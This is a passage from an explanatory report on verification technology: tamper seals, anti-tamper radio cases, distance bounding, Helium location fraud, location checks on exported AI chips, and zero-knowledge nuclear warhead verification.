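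Tolk credits his colleague Don Bauder with the reasoning behind the choice of material. A forger can copy any designed pattern, surface feature or flat pattern, however complicated. A random three-dimensional pattern is the hardest thing to copy. By this reasoning, natural surface fingerprints, such as the fibres on a sheet of paper or fine scratches on metal, are weaker than particle tags. Surface fingerprints may be good enough for a crate of mangoes, but Tolk notes that in some systems an adversary might spend several million dollars to copy a single tag.

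Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, describe how software can score a match:

1. It finds thousands of distinctive light and dark patches in the old image and the new one.
2. It pairs up patches that look alike.
3. It searches for a single combination of shift, rotation and scaling that moves the paired patches onto each other to within one pixel.
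4. The score is the share of patches in the new image that fit.

The test used 4,932 images of 244 tags. Images of the same tag under the same lighting scored 45% on average, with a low of 3.28% because some pictures were out of focus. Pairs that should not match averaged 0.02% and never exceeded 0.46%. A pass mark of 2% would therefore have separated matches from non-matches without error in nearly 1.2 million comparisons. Images of the same tag under different lamps scored as low as images of different tags, so a flat copy that looks right under one lamp should fail under another.

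This is strong evidence that the software can tell one genuine tag from another, but weaker evidence that it can detect forgeries, because the test included no deliberate copies. Gonzales and colleagues also acknowledge that the software could not detect changes to a small area, so someone might cut into a tag and repair it without lowering the score much. Tolk recommends that inspectors also examine tags under a hand-held microscope and take some at random for laboratory analysis.

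### Seals and the people who inspect them

A tag identifies an object, and a seal is supposed to show whether someone has opened the object. Unlike a lock, a seal does not have to keep anyone out. A cheat defeats a seal by opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States studied 244 kinds of seal closely and found ways to defeat all of them. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006). Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person using simple tools:

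| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The prices of the seals varied by a factor of 10,000, but paying more added very little security. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time an attack took.

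The evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks is uneven. For 14% of the 393 attacks, seal users or inspectors examined the attacked seals and failed to detect the tampering, half the time in blind tests. For another 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the tampering would go undetected. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. A careful inspector might have caught some of those attacks, but the seals would look secure only if the team were wrong about a great many of them.

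Better inspection would prevent many of the attacks. Johnston says that 60% have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involve changing how people install and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. His team's presentation, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), describes defeating seals as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". Inspectors should know the likely attacks on the seal they are checking and practise on tampered samples. An inspector who only checks that a seal is present and unbroken, as warehouse staff did with the bags of nickel, is much less likely to detect tampering.

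Johnston also criticizes conventional seals because they have to preserve the evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives a cheat time to hide the damage or fit a fresh counterfeit. His alternative is to install the seal with stored information that is erased when anyone opens it. The cheat then has to restore information they don't know, rather than hide damage. His team has built nearly two dozen prototypes, which it claims are much more secure.

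The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, verified more than 17,000 non-electronic seals in 2021. The IAEA's *small device big effect* describes the traditional type, a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin that joins the ends of a wire loop. Before using a seal, staff scratch random patterns inside the capsule and record them. An inspector later checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna for comparison with the record. The agency therefore learns about a counterfeit only after the inspector has left the site.

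Its new seal removes this delay. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA has adopted an aluminium and polycarbonate seal etched with a unique pattern, which an inspector reads on the spot with a special reader. The IAEA planned to extend its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the old metal seals. Quick results don't by themselves make a seal harder to defeat, but an inspector who finds a problem can question the operator and examine the container while still on site.

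Making a seal more sensitive can cause false alarms. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024) describes an experimental seal from Sandia that contains coloured beads and turns black if air gets in. The random arrangement of the beads also identifies the seal. Of 83 seals made for testing, one changed colour on leaving the air-free chamber, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. All the versions that could hold a wire darkened with age, and after three or four months some looked as if someone had opened them. An inspector could not fairly accuse a factory on that evidence, and a factory that had opened the seal could claim it was a false alarm.

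### Cases that sense intrusion

An electronic case can react to tampering immediately, without waiting for an inspector. The simplest has a switch under the lid. The key-erasing boxes that banks use have a fine conducting mesh around the circuits, which sets off an alarm if someone breaks it. Researchers have also made covers that are themselves physical unclonable functions (PUFs). The device derives its key from the electrical properties of the mesh in the cover, so a hole in the cover should destroy the key even without an alarm.

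Meshes are expensive and hard to extend to a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, use radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so the strength of the received signal at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the interior. The monitor compares each new strength H with the strength H₀ that it recorded when it was set up:

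d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²)

The result, d, is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. Strengths of 10 and 8 give 0.02, while 10 and 1 give 0.80. The monitor averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

Staat and colleagues had a robot insert needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. Detection was more difficult in a working server, because its fans and temperature changes also alter the signal. The team first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Over the next ten days, the system detected a needle 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 of those positions.

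These rates are for a threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm during the test. A real system would have to set its threshold in advance and allow for years of ageing, which would probably lower the rates. The 117 positions also exclude a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. Even in the empty box, needles were hard to detect in the first 10 mm below the lid, and the team expects the underside of the server's main circuit board to be open to attack. The team did not test needles made mostly of plastic, which would disturb the waves less, or attacks by someone who had studied the system.

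In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) identify further problems, including manipulated signals and legal limits on using so many frequencies. They add a panel that changes how it reflects radio waves and report better sensitivity and robustness. The panel could also work like a PUF's challenge, since an attacker replaying an old signal would need one that matched the panel's current setting.

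This approach could be useful against the boards that researchers placed between a server's memory and its socket, because a board is much larger than a needle. The factory's server could sign its totals with a key that the monitor erases at the first alarm. The signed totals would then stop, which would alert the regulator to the intrusion. But the monitor also has to treat a loss of power as an intrusion, since someone could alter it while it was off. An honest factory with a flat battery would therefore need a visit from the regulator before it could report again.

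### Moved tags and altered originals

All these methods can fail if a cheat moves a genuine tag to another object. The factory might lift the tag from its own meter and put it on one that reads low. Tolk recommends an adhesive that breaks into small pieces when peeled. A random pattern inside the container's wall is better still, because there is no tag to remove. Chips have the same weakness as tags, because a PUF identifies its own chip and not the meter around it. The regulator's seal or case therefore has to enclose the chip and the sensor together, and the inspector should check the back of the case as well as the tagged lid.

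A cheat could also alter the object before anyone enrols it. Staat and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that the US National Security Agency could intercept equipment in transit and modify it in ways the recipient was very unlikely to detect. If a meter arrives with a hidden part, the radio monitor will record that part as normal and raise an alarm if someone removes it. A tag on a warhead can identify the same object for twenty years even if that object is a dummy, so inspectors need separate measurements to confirm what they are tagging.

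The stored records also need protection, because anyone who could replace a tag's reference image could later enrol a substitute meter. Two governments can prevent this by exchanging cryptographic commitments to the images on the day they take them. A strong PUF's list of responses must also stay secret, because anyone who stole it could answer challenges without the chip.

Besides assigning meters to factories at random, the regulator should keep each one under watch until its own staff install it. The staff should test each meter with gas of known concentration on the day they attach the tag and seal, because later inspections can only show that it is still the same meter.

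## Proving where a device is

Between inspections, a factory could move its sealed and tagged meter to the chimney of a cleaner plant without breaking the seal. The meter would still sign readings with the right key. To detect the move without a visit, the regulator needs evidence of where the meter is. The most reliable remote evidence comes from timing.

### Timing a reply

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Suppose the regulator sends the meter a fresh random number and receives a signed answer 5 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways, so the meter is at most 750 km away, or about 500 km if the signal went through fibre. The number has to be random, because otherwise the meter could send its answer before the number arrived.

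A distant device can't answer sooner than the signal's round-trip time, but a nearby one can delay its answer. Timing can therefore show that a device is near the regulator's server, but not that it is far away. To show that a device is outside a country, its owner has to show that it is close to somewhere else.

A limit of 500 km is no use for a meter that may have moved across town. For shorter distances, the time the meter takes to sign becomes a problem. If the regulator allows a millisecond for signing and the factory's chip signs almost instantly, the meter can be 150 km farther away than the regulator thinks. In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed distance bounding, which keeps the slow steps out of the timed part:

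1. The meter chooses a list of secret random bits and sends the regulator a commitment to it.
2. The regulator sends one random bit. The meter compares it with the next bit on its list and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. They repeat this for the whole list, and the regulator times every reply.
3. The meter reveals its list and signs a record of all the bits exchanged.

A distant meter that replies early has to guess the regulator's bits, and a stranger who replies for it has to guess the meter's bits. Either has about a one in a million chance of guessing 20 bits in a row correctly. A one-bit reply can take only nanoseconds, and each nanosecond allowed for the reply adds only 15 cm to the meter's possible distance.

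The method assumes the secret bits stay inside the meter. If the factory can read them, it can pass them to an accomplice near the regulator who can reply in time, and the distant meter can sign the record afterwards.

### Two devices posing as one

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009), in *Position Based Cryptography*, studied protocols in which a party's location is its identity. People already rely on location this way when they trust a bank teller because she is behind the bank's window. According to ERCIM News' *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, such protocols are impossible if colluding opponents control all the space that honest parties do not occupy.

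For example, two verifiers might stand 1,200 km apart, with a device's claimed position exactly halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a question at the speed of light. The halves reach the midpoint after 2 milliseconds, so the verifiers expect the answer 4 milliseconds after sending them.

One cheat stands 300 km from the first verifier, another stands 300 km from the second, and nobody is at the midpoint. After 1 millisecond, each cheat intercepts the half of the question sent by the nearer verifier and forwards a copy to the other cheat. The copies arrive 2 milliseconds later, so both cheats have the whole question. Each then sends the answer to the nearer verifier, where it arrives 4 milliseconds after the start. Adding verifiers doesn't help, because the cheats can put a device near each one.

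Chandran and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that attackers can store only part of a very long message. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) showed that attackers who share enough entangled particles can also defeat position checks that use quantum signals, which had looked promising because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

The attack needs two devices that can both give the expected answer. If the answer requires a signature from a key that exists in only one chip, the signal has to reach that chip and return, so the timing limits how far away the chip can be. The location check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, and attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat that protection.

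### Positions the device reports itself

A satellite receiver is much more precise than a timed reply, with errors of a few metres in good conditions. But the receiver calculates its own position and the device then reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the device. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the US think tank IAPS, cites one demonstration in which false signals cost about $200 to produce. In another, researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

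*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that authenticated satellite services, such as the one from Europe's Galileo system, may offer more protection. Authentication makes a signal harder to forge, but someone may still be able to record a genuine one and replay it. The device's owner can also put the antenna in a different place from the device. Satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre.

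Satellite trackers are more useful when anyone with a reason to cheat does not know about them. According to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, Reuters reported that US agencies had hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to see whether anyone diverted them to China. The US government has not officially confirmed this.

### Helium's false hotspots

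Helium, a wireless network that its users own and operate, became a large test of location claims with money at stake. Users buy hotspots, small radio stations that pass on data from devices such as dog-tracking collars, and earn a cryptocurrency for the coverage they provide. The hotspots check each other's locations through a system described in Helium's *Proof of Coverage*, and nobody visits them in person.

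According to Chainscore Labs, a challenger prompts a hotspot to send out a radio message, called a beacon. Other hotspots that receive the beacon, called witnesses, report its signal strength. The network checks whether that strength is plausible for the distance between the claimed positions, and pays no reward if the check fails.

This gave operators a reason to lie about where their hotspots were. Someone with ten hotspots in one flat provides little more coverage than someone with one, but could claim ten addresses around a city and have each hotspot witness the others' beacons. RAKwireless, a hotspot maker, says almost all cheating on the network involves false locations. Since the network pays out a fixed amount each month, what cheats earn comes out of honest operators' share. A customer might also plan a project around a hotspot that isn't there.

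The radio data can expose such a group. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so two hotspots 10 metres apart that claim to be 10 km apart will receive each other's signals at about a million times the expected power. But an operator who controls both can weaken the signal or change the reported figure. Reports from hotspots outside the group are harder to fake. Hotspots run by honest operators near the claimed addresses should receive the beacons, and if only the group's own members do, something is probably wrong. Outsiders could also study these patterns because Helium published claimed locations and challenges on its blockchain, as APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022) explains.

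In January 2022 the community voted to let Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, keep a denylist of cheating hotspots. In the first version, challengers with certain firmware stopped testing the listed hotspots and discarded witness reports from them, according to Nova Labs. Other manufacturers could choose whether to take part. Later, central servers excluded listed hotspots from rewards.

The list also included honest people's hotspots. Someone who moved house and forgot to update the hotspot's address looked like a cheat, and Helium's *Denylist Beta* advises owners to check the address first. An honest hotspot surrounded by false ones was a harder case, because it could take part in fraudulent checks without its owner knowing. Helium (2023) reports that methods for tracing guilt through the network gave some useful results but no clear threshold for blaming an individual hotspot, and concludes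 that the available data probably did not allow a good solution. Its alternative was to refuse payment for a suspicious link between two hotspots without punishing either one elsewhere.

How much cheating the list prevented is unclear. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) says the vote was a response to "widespread abuse", while the Helium Foundation blames "a small number of malicious actors" and calls the checking system a triumph because it drove deployment of hundreds of thousands of hotspots. In August 2023, 19 months after the vote, Helium replaced the list's detection methods and began generating it weekly, which suggests that the first version had not solved the problem. HeliumGeek's *Understanding HIP131 and Its Impact on Your Mobile PoC Rewards* describes a later rule against similar cheating on Helium's mobile-phone network. The rule can affect the rewards of hotspots with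 inaccurate location data.

The mapping network Hivemapper shows how such errors could spread. Its drivers collect street-level pictures, and it wants several independent sources to confirm their coordinates. One source it chose was Helium, which had over 938,000 hotspots at the time. A driver who invents a route would have to get past two systems. But if the nearest hotspots have false addresses, the check could support a false route or cast doubt on an honest one.

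### Where exported AI chips go

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers send them there through other countries. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate of 100,000 for that year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. The evidence that the trade exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

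That case also shows how a visual inspection can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the indictment's allegations that the accused had already shipped the real servers to China and displayed non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines run. A signed reply from a working chip would be even better evidence.

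### Timed pings from Osaka

Brass and Aarne propose checking chips remotely with landmarks, trusted servers at known locations. The chip proves its identity with its built-in key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. With a one-way time of T milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

D = 200 × T

They illustrate this with a landmark in Osaka and real internet measurements between cities. A chip in a Tokyo data centre would have a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If its buyer resold it to a company in Shanghai, the time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km. The longer time would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the chip is in China.

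The result depends on the signal speed assumed in the formula. Radio and laser links through air are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use 300 km per millisecond. The Tokyo chip could then be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, which no longer rules out Shanghai, about 1,370 km from Osaka. A landmark in Tokyo would restore a useful margin. IAPS warns that at the higher speed, perhaps more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are would fail to show that they are close enough.

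Internet routes cause many of these failures. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. Landmarks therefore must be close to the chips, especially near borders. A chip in the Polish city of Gdansk would have to respond to a local landmark within about 1 millisecond to show that it was not in Kaliningrad, a Russian city roughly 100 km away.

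*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used limits based on the speed of light to check the location of a rented cloud GPU. It reports that the measurements ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. One of the 169 measuring stations reported an impossibly fast reply because its own registered location was wrong. The method discarded that station, but the error shows that a verifier has to check the stations' positions too.

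The scheme would be cheap compared with the value of the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million.

### What a spoofer would need

Different location checks are vulnerable to different attacks. To fool a check based on response times, a smuggler who wants a chip in Shanghai to appear to be in Tokyo has to make its replies arrive sooner, which is much harder than delaying them.

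| What the spoofer controls | What it makes possible | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's internet connection | Extra delay, which makes the location vaguer | A rule that treats a slow reply as a failed check |
| A private fibre line | Replies faster than normal internet traffic | The speed of light in fibre |
| A radio or laser link | Replies faster than fibre allows | The speed of light in a vacuum |
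| Some of the landmarks | False measurements | More landmarks, in places the spoofer cannot reach |
| A copy of the chip's key | Another computer near the landmark answers for the chip | Better protection of the key, or a check of the chip's physical features |

Extra delay is a serious problem for a system that estimates a chip's location. IAPS cites a study in which delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The problem is much smaller if the owner has to prove that the chip is near an approved landmark, because extra delay makes the chip appear farther away.

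IAPS also raises concerns about private lines, which might cost between $100 and $1,500 per mile each month. Such a line can produce a false location in a system that converts time to distance using typical internet speeds. It shouldn't defeat the Osaka limit, since the formula already assumes a straight, uncongested fibre. Taking over landmarks is a more powerful attack. In another study IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

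A copied key defeats even a perfect timing check, because the computer that answers with it really is near the landmark. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of its key. They identified up to 100% of GPUs correctly, but only in small tests. Software models have imitated arbiter circuits, which is a reason for caution about GPU fingerprints until someone has seriously tried to copy one.

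### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected from the internet. The landmarks then receive no reply, whether the chip is in a Shanghai data centre, in a warehouse, on a ship or thrown away. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timed checks give little information between export and installation, so the checks would miss a chip diverted on the way. The US export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would need a register of who owns each chip and where it should be, and somebody would have to follow up on chips that do not reply.

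Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that the agency choose serial numbers at random and require owners to send the matching chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a company has diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips and the agency asks for 30, there is about a 96% chance that the request includes at least one missing chip. A smuggler might fly a chip back in time, so the proposal would require owners to use an established courier. Embassy staff would also have to detect serial numbers moved to other chips, which they could do by powering up each chip and having it sign a random number.

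### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026. By early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

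Timed pings are only one of about four options in the bill, along with periodic inspections, and the Commerce Department would choose among them, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a layperson's reading of the committee's text. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a company time to move incriminating equipment. The allegations against the people linked to Super Micro support this concern, since preparing replica servers takes time.

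Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said on 30 November 2026 that it would require its own software, Fleet Intelligence, at neoclouds outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that an open-source program on each server reads operating data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can also confirm the hardware's identity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

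That number shows how widely customers have installed the software, not how well it would resist a smuggler. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement starts. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai. A smuggler's front company may never install the software, in which case Nvidia's planned physical inspections matter more.

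### Objections from the industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Transformer mentions a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the company's software now uses the same principle, so the claim that timed checks are infeasible looks weak. The association's objection that they are untested is stronger, because nobody has shown how they perform against smugglers with money and time.

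China objects to who would control the checks. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. According to ZDNet Korea, the American bill does not require remote shutdown. A foreign buyer still has reason to be wary, because it cannot easily check the firmware inside a chip the way it can read the code of an open-source program.

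A timed check could reveal less than Fleet Intelligence does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with suitable secure hardware could contact the landmarks without identifying itself. It would work out its position and sign only a statement that it is in an allowed area. This would keep a data centre's address private, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's measurement, and the buyer would have to trust that the chip sends nothing else.

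## Confirming a warhead without learning its design

A country that let foreign inspectors measure its nuclear warheads would risk leaking far more dangerous secrets than the buyer of a foreign chip would. Treaties between the United States and Russia, such as New START, avoided this risk by limiting missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without measuring the warheads. A treaty that also covered stored warheads, or gave a country credit for each one it dismantled, would need a way to tell real warheads from dummies. Otherwise the country that owns the weapons, known in arms control as the host, could dismantle dummies and keep the real warheads.

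The inspectors therefore have to confirm that an object is a real warhead of the declared type without learning its design. The design could help another country build a bomb and reveal weaknesses in the host's weapons.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Inspectors can check attributes, which are general properties that any such warhead should have. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, between the United States, Russia and the IAEA, relied on the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass of it and limits on its mix of isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in weight. Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239. The attributes must be vague enough not to reveal the design, so a plain lump of suitable plutonium would pass all three tests. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*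 that once the two sides agree on the limits, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected.

Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides already accept as real. A detailed radiation measurement is specific enough to the warhead's design that the lump of plutonium would no longer pass. But the measurement also reveals much of that design, so the host has even more reason to keep it secret.

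Both methods normally need an information barrier, a box of electronics that analyses the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host fears that the box has a hidden function that stores or transmits the design, while the inspector fears that the host, who usually keeps the box before the inspection, has rigged it to approve dummies. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) consider it exceedingly difficult to show that such a box has no hidden functions, and perhaps impossible to show this to everyone's satisfaction.

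### Topping up a detector to a fixed total

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a comparison that never records the secret measurement. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object onto an array of detectors. Some parts of the object block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand. The host chooses this preload so that it and the expected count always add up to the same total.

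The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles from every exposure therefore accumulate in the tube without any electronics, and nobody should be able to tell the preloaded bubbles from the later ones.

Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would record 5,000 bubbles, and a true warhead lets through only enough neutrons for 2,000. The host preloads 3,000, so the total is about 5,000. Another detector, behind a denser part of the warhead, might record only 1,200, so the host preloads 3,800 to reach the same total. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, here 71. The inspector sees that every detector is close to 5,000, the total both sides agreed on in advance, and learns nothing about the design.

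If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the first detector ends up with 5,300. This is more than four standard deviations too high, a total that a true warhead would rarely produce by chance.

The preload must vary randomly as well. If the host put in exactly 3,000 bubbles every time, only the other 2,000 would vary, and the totals would spread by about 45 instead of 71. An inspector who collected many totals could work out the secret count from that spread.

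Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps of an inspection. In simplified form:

1. The two sides choose the objects to inspect and at least one reference warhead. They put each in a sealed container and bring them all to the same site under guard.
2. They agree on the total that every detector should reach.
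3. The inspector announces the angles from which she wants to measure and the detector positions.
4. The host works out the expected counts in private and preloads one set of detectors for the reference warhead and one for the object under test. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
5. The inspector chooses which set to use on which item.
6. The beam delivers the same measured dose of neutrons to both items.
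7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the items match, every detector should be close to the agreed total.

The fifth step protects the inspector against dishonest preloads. The host could give the fake its own preload of 2,700, which would bring its total to 5,000. But the host has to prepare both sets before it knows which one the inspector will use on the fake. If she swaps them, the fake ends up with 5,300 and the reference warhead with 4,700. Each round has a one in two chance of exposing the host, and five rounds with new preloads raise that to 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. This assumes that a mismatch is always large enough to notice.

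Testing many items together is faster. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of ten items, one of them the reference warhead. If the other nine are identical fakes with matching preloads, there is a 10% chance that the one honest preload goes to the reference warhead and the host escapes detection. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, the host's total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

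### An experiment with metal cubes

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations of a test object made of rings, some of them tungsten. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) shows simulated results for replacing the tungsten with lead and for removing 543 grams of tungsten, about 7% of the total.

Philippe and colleagues then tested the principle on real objects. They arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. Each exposure took about four minutes. They repeated it ten times and added the counts, for an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. Besides an arrangement that matched the reference, they tried four that did not:

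| Object under the hood | Chance that a matching object would differ at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The system clearly detected three of the fakes. The fourth would have failed the test at a 5% significance threshold but passed at 1%. The 5% threshold would also reject one genuine warhead in 20, so inspectors would have to repeat the test. Counting more bubbles would also help, because four times as many make a given percentage difference stand out twice as clearly.

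The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It supports the principle of the preload but does not show how well the method would detect a careful imitation of a warhead.

### Telling isotopes apart

Fast neutrons have a more basic limitation, because they pass through different isotopes of plutonium in almost the same way. The original test might not detect a host replacing weapon-grade plutonium with less valuable plutonium from power reactors. Glaser and Goldston suggest adding a second beam of slower neutrons, which cause fission much more readily in some isotopes than in others. They simulated this with plutonium spheres containing 93.7% and 81.2% plutonium-239.

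*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) instead proposed using gamma rays. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at a few sharply defined energies and then emits new ones, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. A beam passes through the warhead and hits a metal foil containing the same isotopes. If the warhead contains more of an isotope, fewer gamma rays at the energies that isotope absorbs reach the foil, so the foil emits fewer new ones.

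Thick shielding ensures that the detectors measure only the foil's glow. The host keeps the foil's composition secret, so the inspector cannot tell whether a thick warhead or a thin foil made the glow weak. But she can measure the reference warhead and a second object with the same foil and check whether the two glows match.

Vavrek and colleagues tested this on depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per square centimetre of the beam, so an ordinary radiograph would probably miss the substitution. Each measurement took about an hour. The fakes made entirely with lead differed from the genuine object by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. When the team measured the genuine object again the next day, the result differed from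 the first measurement by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed slightly. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have flagged every fake and passed the genuine object.

Real warheads would take longer, because they are thicker and the isotopes in their fuel give a weaker signal. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a special facility, with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors, would cost about $5 million. It could expose a lead fake of one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, but the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours.

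The gamma-ray method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's spectrum and not just a flat result. Each isotope produces several peaks, and she might be able to combine them to work out how much of the isotope the warhead contains. The host can add plates of unknown thickness to the beam so that she can calculate only an upper limit.

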